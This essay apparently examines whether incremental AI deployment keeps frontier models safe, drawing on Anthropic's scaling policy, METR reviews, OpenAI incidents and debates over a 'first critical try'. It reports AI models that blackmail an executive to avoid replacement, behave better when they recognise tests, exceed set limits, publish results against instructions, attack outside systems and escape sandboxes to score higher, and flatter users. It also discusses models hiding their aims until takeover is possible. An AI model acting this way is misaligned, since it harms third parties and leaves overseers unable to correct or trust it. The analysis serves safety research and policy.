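The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required the company to repeat its main tests whenever effective compute had risen fourfold, or after three months of other improvements. The policy also called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that passed the tests was supposed to have at most a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next tests and still be at most two-thirds of the dangerous amount. In SafeOpt's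 terms, the buffer was the safety margin and the fourfold increase was the step.

It was hard to predict how quickly capabilities would rise. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it had not designed some of its tests to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It considered the risk minimal, partly because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold figure, kept the fourfold trigger, and allowed six months of other improvements between tests instead of three. The company could still measure its progress since the last tests, but it no longer had a fixed estimate of how much progress was safe.

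Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model in public use on a chosen date, and any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Internal models that carry out large-scale research entirely on their own always count as posing such risks. Anthropic must set out its evidence and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify it.

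A Risk Report describes the baseline in much more detail than the earlier policy required, but it does not limit the next step. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. These analyses can come after the step, and Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

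A schedule in months also allows larger steps when progress speeds up. In the policy's illustration, effective compute grows ninefold a year, threefold from more computation and threefold from better algorithms, so six months covers a threefold increase. If progress doubles in speed, as the policy defines it, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and six months covers a ninefold increase. The old fourfold trigger would have required new tests about every seven and a half months in the first case and about every four months in the second.

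However, there was a good argument against the old thresholds. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund report the company's concern that the thresholds created a perverse incentive. Crossing one could mean very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had done so. Engineers tuning a robot have no such reason to misread its sensors. Williams and Freund came to think the new policy's openness partly made up for what it had lost, but they also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

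### Comparing a new model with an old one

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, defines a small step by comparing two models. Its chapter on safety and security details what the EU's AI Act requires from developers of the most capable models. For each type of risk, a developer can choose a "safe reference model" that either passed the full risk assessment or was on the market before the code appeared. The developer must also know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

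A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant tests of dangerous capabilities, apart from small differences that do not materially raise the risk.
3. It has no known differences, for example in its design or safeguards, that are likely to raise the risk.

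Developers can skip some of the usual work for such a model, including the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise expects.

This is a sensible way to save effort on minor updates. It also mostly avoids the problem of the unknown slope, because a model that is no more capable than the last one is only a small step from it. But most new frontier models are more capable. For these, the developer has to do the full assessment and decide whether the risk is acceptable, and the code does not set a maximum step. The code also lets some models serve as the baseline without the full assessment because they were already on sale, which is weaker evidence of safety than the code requires for newer models.

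Anthropic tried another approach in 2025, when it argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic claimed this assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. This kind of argument comes closest to SafeOpt, because the developer has to say in advance how far from the baseline the evidence still holds. A model outside the scope would need a new argument.

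Developers also have to decide whether to compare a new model with their previous model, with rival models or with a fixed point in the past. If they always use their previous model, the baseline can drift as small increases in risk add up. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's policy suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Elsewhere the policy lets the company argue that its models add little to the risk from other developers' systems. If this argument is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board has to approve it, and Anthropic has to publish what it knows about its competitors. The extra scrutiny is warranted because a model can look safe beside its rivals when all of them are dangerous.

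### Why is today's baseline safe?

However developers measure a step, they also need to know why their current models pose little risk, because only some of the reasons will still hold for the next model.

The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

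Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says it did not change any of its conclusions.

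Limited capability is a good reason to consider a model safe today, because a model that cannot carry out a complicated plan in secret will not do so, whatever its goals are. But each step to a stronger model removes some of this protection, whereas good alignment or monitoring might remain effective after the step.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would attempt serious sabotage, a 1 per cent chance that it would be capable of succeeding if nobody intervened, and a 50 per cent chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05 per cent. Now suppose a stronger model has a 50 per cent chance of being capable enough, and nothing else changes. The risk rises fiftyfold to 2.5 per cent, although the new model is no worse aligned. To bring it back to 0.05 per cent, the developer could reduce the chance of an attempt to 1 per cent and the chance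 that safeguards fail to 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much alignment and safeguards may need to improve as models grow more capable.

A good record with weak models is also poor evidence about the other two figures. If the model in this example would have only a 1 per cent chance of doing visible harm if it tried, a year without harm should lower our estimate of the chance that it would try from 10 per cent to about 9.9 per cent. We would learn more from catching it in a failed attempt, but that requires good monitoring, and the quality of the monitoring is also in doubt.

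Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing, so a company can believe its baseline is safer than it is, as Anthropic did. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. After discovering the gap, Anthropic gave the earlier period a worse rating for risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. The commentary also notes that Anthropic's rating for misalignment risk had risen from "very low" to "low" since its previous report, in February.

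Even the evidence that models lack dangerous abilities is getting weaker. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report in May and agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but thought the report's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR was more persuaded by what had happened since the model's release, including the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field.

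In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and the tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This was partly because the model made mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions and choosing poor measures of success, and partly because its progress looked roughly in line with the trend.

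By November, METR was less sure where the baseline lay. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

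In SafeOpt, both trends reduce how far one can safely step. With an exact measurement of 10, a floor of 6 and a maximum slope of 2, the engineers could move by 2. If after some progress they measure a safety of 8, with a possible error of 1.5, they have to calculate from 6.5 and can move by only 0.25. AI developers who rely on their models' limited capabilities are in a similar position, but METR's finding that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend suggests that their steps are not getting shorter.

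A developer can justify larger steps by finding reasons other than limited capabilities to think a model is safe. In its policy, Anthropic accepts that a first argument against sabotage may "rely heavily on capability limitations", but expects later ones to draw on monitoring, restrictions on what models can do inside the company, and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive. The best time to gather this evidence is while the capability argument still holds, because researchers can then test a monitoring system on a model that is too weak to do serious damage if the system fails. Anthropic also warns in the policy that more advanced models might do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and might manipulate the evidence.

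## Does experience with one AI model tell us whether the next is safe?

Testing a monitoring system on a weak model is useful only if the results still apply to a stronger one. The same is true of anything else developers learn from a small step. OpenAI expects much of what it learns from one model to apply to the next, and bases its policy of iterative deployment on that expectation.

OpenAI used to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do any intellectual task as well as a person) would arrive in one sudden leap. In such a "discontinuous world", developers could prepare for the leap only by treating weaker systems more cautiously than they seemed to require. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In this "continuous world", developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. They learn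 things from real use that laboratory tests miss, so OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

The argument depends on capabilities rising gradually and on lessons about safety carrying over from one model to the next. OpenAI is less confident about the second assumption, calling what it learned from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

### The release of GPT-2

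OpenAI gives its language model GPT-2 as an example of the older, discontinuous view. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full model because it feared malicious use. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes a version of OpenAI's passage that called this kind of caution "disproportionate" to a system's apparent power, where the current wording is "outsized".

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. In February it published a version with 124 million weights and gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration. Versions with 355 million and 774 million weights followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, outside researchers found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI saw no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it. Researchers at Cornell University asked people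 how credible the models' writing was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in these decisions, objected to the company's account of them. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports his view that the release already followed iterative deployment and was not based on expecting a sudden leap to AGI. Brundage also worried that if OpenAI treats its past caution as a mistake, people with concerns about a new model may need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company acts.

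The history supports Brundage. OpenAI released a smaller model, studied what happened, and used the results to decide whether to release a larger one. GPT-2 did little harm, but nobody knew that in February 2019. Mowshowitz defends the caution on these grounds, and adds that the point of a staged release is to find out whether a model is harmful while the developer can still turn it off. OpenAI could turn off only the sizes of GPT-2 whose weights it had not yet published.

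Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would fit this pattern, since some could differ greatly from anything the company had deployed before.

### Approximate continuity

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) states the assumption of gradual progress more precisely. It assumes that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably as developers use more computation, data and research effort, and calls this approximate continuity.

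The assumption is about these inputs, not calendar time. If AI systems took over much of the research, the effort going into AI could grow enormously within months, and capabilities could increase sharply within the year without violating the assumption.

Shah and colleagues can also accept some jumps, if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A model should not go from complete failure at a task to reliable success in one step. Jumps should be rare enough for developers to deal with each one with reasonable effort. If a model suddenly improves at one narrow task, its other weaknesses will probably stop it from carrying out a complicated harmful plan.

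Some of their evidence comes from the history of technology. When many people are already working hard on an improvement, they divide the work into smaller problems. Solving one usually leaves another holding up progress, so large jumps are rare.

They also cite studies of AI models. Owen (2024) predicted average scores on broad tests after a tenfold increase in computation, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that a single factor, something like general competence, rose smoothly as computation grew 100,000-fold.

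A prediction error of 20 points is small enough to rule out a leap from chatbots to superintelligence, but it may be too large for deciding whether the next model is safe. Suppose a developer considers a score of 70 per cent dangerous and predicts that its next model will score 55. With an error of 20 points, the model could score 75. In the terms of SafeOpt, the algorithm for tuning robots, approximate continuity rules out sudden jumps but does not establish how quickly scores can change from one model to the next.

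Individual abilities are harder to predict than average performance. Researchers call it "emergence" when larger models suddenly succeed at a task that smaller ones could hardly do. Shah and colleagues found that such jumps seldom exceed 50 percentage points, and that only a few went from guessing to over 90 per cent, including GPT-3's on a set of mathematical word problems. In their two examples, training computation had grown about tenfold or more, so developers who tested at smaller intervals might have seen the change coming.

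The way researchers score a test can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it will complete the task only 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step it will succeed 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent per step it will succeed 90 per cent of the time. A researcher who scored the individual steps would see gradual improvement.

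But this is not very reassuring if the task is a cyberattack, because only the completed attack does the damage. Shah and colleagues concede that the measure that jumps is often the one we care about, and that researchers may find the smooth one only afterwards. They also point out that after a model's release, outsiders could discover a new way of prompting or equipping it that makes it much more capable. The baseline would then change even though the developer had taken no step.

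In *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, Mowshowitz objects that continuous capabilities do not imply continuous behaviour. A model may start to behave quite differently once it is capable enough for a new strategy to work. Shah and colleagues use continuity to predict which dangerous abilities will come next, so that developers can prepare safeguards in time rather than learn from severe harms after they happen. This is a more modest use of the assumption than OpenAI's, but it still depends on recognising the ability when it arrives.

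### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that even perfectly smooth progress would not solve the main problem. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people can survive their mistakes and learn from them before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. Once it is that powerful, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Yudkowsky had earlier written about a "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin* (2022).

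Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a weak AI's good behaviour reveals little about what it wants, because even one that wanted to take over would be foolish to try while people could stop it. *A Closer Look at Before And After*, an online supplement to their book, compares this with making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a safe dictator of the country, when he knows the townspeople can still overpower him. Any test that people are sure to survive is one in which the AI cannot take over, so nobody can safely test how it will behave when it can.

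Researchers could try to trick an AI into believing it had a real opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the researchers would need a theory of the AI's thinking to know whether the deception had worked, and that this theory would be untested on a superintelligence.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with NASA's Mars Observer. Engineers lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes, could test parts in vacuum chambers, and understood the physics far better than anyone understands the inside of a neural network, but it still had not reproduced the conditions that mattered.

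### Would there be warning signs?

Critics mostly accept that there may be a first critical try, but argue that people can learn enough beforehand to get it right. Carlsmith (2024) argues in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that a try can be critical without being a reason to worry. For example, anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because the water might contain a deadly poison. People also landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising in similar but less dangerous conditions. Carlsmith adds that developers can try to prevent any single AI from being able to take over, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. This is harder if the world relies on other AI systems for its defence, because they might cooperate with the AI they are supposed to restrain.

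In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, one reader points out that the dispute is about whether people will learn enough from experiments with weaker models. Yudkowsky does not claim that such experiments are useless. Another reader replies that Yudkowsky's examples cannot settle the dispute, because they do not measure how much of what we learn from weak models will apply to strong ones. Careful preparation can fail, as it did with the Mars Observer, or succeed, as it did with the Moon landing.

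In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Boaz Barak (2025), a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, gives a more specific reason to expect warnings. He imagines many generations of AI systems gradually taking on more work, as if the colleague in the analogy became a real mayor, then governed a province, and only later the country. If these systems had harmful aims, Barak expects some would fail visibly, in increasingly serious ways, long before they could kill everyone. To avoid this, they would have to hide their aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. People's defences would also improve with help from AI.

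The strength of this reply depends on how often a deceptive model would give itself away. A model that slipped on average once in every 1,000 opportunities would have more than a 99 per cent chance of slipping at least once in 5,000. If it slipped only once in a million, the chance would be about half a per cent. Developers also have to notice the slip and draw the right conclusion. Barak accepts that they might explain failures away, in which case humanity would have missed all of its many chances.

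A commenter on Barak's post describes a situation in which warnings would stop too early. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose models can reliably hide harmful aims above a capability of 50 and can take over at 80. Researchers could catch and study deceptive models below 50, but those at 60 and 70 would look safe. Progress could be just as smooth if models could hide their aims only above 90, but then researchers would catch the deceptive ones before any could take over.

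Barak doubts that a model at 60 would wait for a later one to take over, because waiting would require it to care about the later model's success as if it were its own. The doubt is reasonable, but it concerns what AI systems will want, which a steady rise in test scores doesn't show.

Anthropic also relies on catching failures. Its *Putting up Bumpers* argues that even if developers cannot ensure that a model is aligned, they may be able to detect misalignment and correct it. It compares safeguards to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Yudkowsky uses the Viking 1 lander as a warning about such plans. Engineers could repair the lander on Mars by sending it new software, but in 1982 an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and it could no longer receive corrections.

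Some critics think the case for a single fatal test is too vague to assess. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of an AI company, complain in a long reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book that it offers no theory that data could disprove (quoted in *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*). The complaint has some force, because Yudkowsky and Soares would expect weak models to behave well whether or not the models were safe. But the optimists have a similar problem if they treat good behaviour as evidence of safety and every failure as a useful warning. According to Lawfare, one question the book leaves open is what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

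### Conditions for fair warning

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being switched off. The developer puts an off switch where the AI can reach it only with abilities that are beginning to be worrying, such as the ability to break out of a deliberately weak enclosure. An AI too weak to reach the switch does useful work as its second-best option. An AI that can reach it switches itself off, which warns people that they are approaching danger.

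Conitzer describes an AI by a list of its capabilities. For every dangerous list *c*, there must be a lower one *a*, with every capability weaker than in *c*, such that:

- (a) Any AI at or above *a* can reach the switch.
- (b) Developers try an AI *b* that lies between *a* and *c*, and finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger.
- (c) This AI does switch itself off immediately.
- (d) Developers then stop making stronger AI.

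If all four hold, developers never create a dangerous AI, because they would first try a weaker one that could reach the switch. That AI would switch itself off, and the developers would stop there.

Conitzer calls condition (b), the limit on step size, "fair warning". Suppose we can measure capability with one number, an AI can reach the switch at 50, and danger begins at 60. If each model is less than 10 points better than the last, one of them must score between 50 and 60. If models improve by 25 points at a time and we don't know where in the sequence this range falls, the chance that a model scores within it is 10/25, or 40 per cent.

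The same conditions apply to small steps in general if we replace the switch with any visible sign of danger. (a) Every danger must have a sign, (b) developers must build and study a model strong enough to show the sign but too weak to do the damage, (c) the model must actually show it, and (d) people must respond. Approximate continuity makes (b) easier to meet but doesn't help with the others. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is mainly an objection to (c), because an AI that wants to take over has a reason to hide the sign.

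Conitzer's design instead gives the AI a reason to reveal itself, but Conitzer concedes that training might produce an AI that only seems to have the intended goal. Developers might also violate (a) by overlooking a dangerous ability, or (d) by making the switch harder to reach after a shutdown and trying again.

### Did people see new capabilities coming?

Recent evidence on condition (b) is mixed. Broad trends have been fairly predictable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) measured the length of the software tasks that AI models could complete half the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months among the newest models. In February 2025 the best model managed tasks of about an hour. At the seven-month rate, that would grow to about two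 and a half hours by November, and at the four-month rate to nearly five. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was 4 hours 49 minutes. This almost exactly matched the faster trend, but nobody could be sure in advance which trend to use, and the estimate's margin of error ran from under two hours to over twenty.

People have been worse at predicting specific achievements. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

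Claude Mythos Preview was a more worrying surprise. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, not from training specifically for this task.

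METR found that the newer Mythos 5 was roughly on trend, which suggests that this jump was narrow enough to tolerate by Shah and colleagues' standards. But a narrow ability can be dangerous if it is the last one an attacker needs. Although the trend had not predicted this ability, testing gave Anthropic useful warning of it before a public release.

### When models recognise a test

Condition (c) fails if a model behaves well because it detects a test. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92.

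Recognising a test can change what a model does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave models a fictional office job in which they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said it thought the situation was real, but in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was in a test.

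These figures also show how comparing successive models can mislead. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests. It will blackmail people in about 16 per cent of them overall (0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 55.1). If the next model recognises 99 per cent of tests and is otherwise identical, the rate in testing will be about 7 per cent. The new model would appear more than twice as safe, even though it would be just as dangerous in real use.

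Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But they found that the model was less likely to take such actions when it recognised a test, and they could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement. In early 2026 Apollo examined a version of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no serious misalignment, but did not consider the result strong evidence either way because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

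Researchers can partly correct for a model's ability to recognise tests. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to recognise them, the model sometimes behaved worse, though it still mostly avoided the worst behaviour of earlier models. This gives a less favourable estimate of the model's behaviour, but the estimate is reliable only if researchers have found all the relevant signals.

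Monitoring real use gets around the problem more directly, as it did with Mythos Preview, and is the best argument for OpenAI's approach. It can show developers how a model handles the power it already has, but not what the model would do with enough power to take over, because they would have to give it that power first.

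## Can a step be taken back, and do developers hold back when rivals do not?

Monitoring a model in real use protects people only if the developer can take the model back when the monitors find something wrong. How much a developer can take back depends on how far the model has spread. Roughly in order, from the easiest stage to undo to the hardest:

| Stage | What the developer can take back | What it cannot |
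|---|---|---|
| Use by its own employees | The model, within hours | Anything the model has already sent or done outside the company |
| Access for trusted partners | Access, from customers it knows by name | What the partners have learned |
| Public access through its servers | Everyone's access | Harm already done, and other models trained on the answers |
| Dependence by users and firms | Access, at a high cost to them | Habits, and work built around the model |
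| Open weights | Its own copies | Every copy that someone has downloaded |

A developer doesn't choose the fourth stage, dependence, which develops as people come to rely on a public model. A model can also skip stages through theft. If someone steals the weights of a model that only employees use, the developer can't recall them, just as it couldn't if it had published them. The earlier stages are therefore reversible only while the weights are secure. Outsiders can also copy a model, though less completely, through distillation, by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. The copy keeps what it has learned even after the developer withdraws the original.

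Trusted partners also keep what they have learned. If Anthropic had cut off the security firms using Claude Mythos Preview, those firms would still have known about the software flaws they had found. This is harmless if a partner wants to repair the flaws, but one that wanted to exploit them could do so without the model.

### A pause inside OpenAI

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry by Paul Erdős. The company had built the model to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened during the model's limited, monitored use inside the company.

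Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. The new model often kept trying, and it sometimes exceeded the limits OpenAI had set. The company's tests before deployment had not revealed this, and tests designed for models that do shorter tasks may miss such behaviour.

OpenAI paused access and worked on the model and its safeguards. Researchers turned the failures into new tests, and found that improving the model's results on them also improved its behavior in real use. They noticed that their models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained the new model to remember them.

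They also changed the monitoring. Many safety controls check each action separately, but in a session that lasts for days, a series of acceptable actions can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. The new monitor reviews the whole session. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then allowed limited internal use again, and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

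This is close to how supporters of small steps expect the strategy to work. OpenAI found a problem while few people had access, stopped, made changes and started again on a small scale. But the replays covered only known failures, and OpenAI acknowledges that a replayed task might not trigger the same misbehavior again.

OpenAI could not take everything back either. In one internal test, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it discovered a better method. OpenAI had told it to share the result only inside the company, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which called for publication. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several contestants had already seen it and used the method. Six successive world records cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The discovery was harmless,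 but closing the submission would not have contained a dangerous one any better.

A more serious incident became public in July. While trying to score higher on a test, AI agents from OpenAI had attacked the computer systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training. In late September, OpenAI said that its agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that it was pausing training a second time.

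Amodei (2026) grants in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the July attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but argues that more capable agents that were equally misaligned could have caused a catastrophe. The model in these cases was still inside the company, where a developer should find it easiest to reverse a step. OpenAI could switch off its own systems, but it could not undo what the agents had already done to other people's systems.

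### A flattering update and a model people missed

OpenAI showed in April 2025 how quickly a company can undo a public release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company began updating GPT‑4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on a Thursday and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

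By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The feedback delay was therefore about three days, and the response time, from learning of the harm to correcting it, was about two days. This was fast, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so many of them could have talked to the faulty version before OpenAI replaced it.

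OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. A sycophantic model tends to do well in such a trial, because the behaviour that makes it harmful also makes it pleasant to use. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and based its decision on the users' reactions. It later said this was the wrong decision.

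OpenAI's internal trial in 2026 was also small, but it revealed the problem because people were watching what the model did. In 2025 the company mainly measured user satisfaction. Limiting a step to a few people gives a developer time to notice harm, but the developer has to be looking for the right kind.

The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI initially thought the changes might have caused the sycophancy in combination. It concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch," a lesson similar to Popper's warning that people who change many things at once cannot tell which change caused which result.

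Few people objected to losing a version that was only days old. But in August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT‑5 and removed GPT‑4o, which had been available for fifteen months, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, and it kept GPT‑4o in ChatGPT until February 2026.

OpenAI could have kept GPT‑4o offline in August, and presumably would have if the model had been clearly dangerous. But if the evidence of danger had been weak, the protests would have been a strong reason to wait for more evidence. Firms can become just as dependent on a model as individual users. Anthropic says that the accounting company KPMG is building Claude into its core business and making it available to more than 276,000 employees, so a sudden withdrawal would disrupt the company's operations.

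Dependence can therefore cancel the benefit of being able to go back. In the earlier example of a technology with a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, trying it first was better than waiting to learn more, as long as the loss from abandoning it was less than 10. Suppose this loss starts at zero and grows by 2 with every month of use. If people need three months to discover the harm, the loss will be 6, and trying the technology is still the better choice. If they need six months, the loss will be 12, and they should have waited.

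### Making a model safer before publishing it

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to deal with the dangers before release. The Chinese developer Moonshot dealt with some of them in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

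The previous model had scored 33 per cent. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points; it rose by 48, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the increase. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further on the kind of material that Moonshot left out. The company made the step somewhat smaller, but it was still large and nobody can reverse it.

Moonshot released the model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, so for twelve days it could still have withdrawn the model. Other developers of open models could deliberately use such an interval by running a model on their own servers for several months and publishing the weights only if no serious problem appeared. They would learn how people misuse the model while they could still withdraw it, although criminals who expected the weights to be published might wait until then to misuse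 it.

### Pressure on the steps that are hardest to undo

Being able to withdraw a model is of little use if the developer doesn't want to. An economic model suggests that financial pressure affects a developer's decisions most when a step is hard to reverse. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a firm that can improve its product through a cheap, easily reversed "patch" or a costlier "pivot", such as a new base model, that is hard to reverse. Debt doesn't affect when the firm makes patches, because anyone who took over the firm could easily undo them. But debt can distort the timing of pivots, and the size of the distortion depends on how much it would cost the new owners to switch back.

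The firm in this model also publishes less about performance and safety just before a major release. If real developers do the same, outsiders will know least about an AI system just before the developer takes its largest step. Buhai proposes ways to check these predictions against companies' release notes and safety reports, but the paper is theoretical. It measures reversibility by what a change costs the firm and its owners, and leaves out lasting harm to everyone else.

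AI developers worry more about competitors than about lenders. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

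Anthropic once promised to resist this pressure. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training or delay a release whenever it could build more capable models faster than it could add matching safeguards. A later version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, but required it to then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

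In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment. It said it had expected its thresholds to give clear warnings that would persuade other companies and governments to act, but had found itself in a "zone of ambiguity" instead. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

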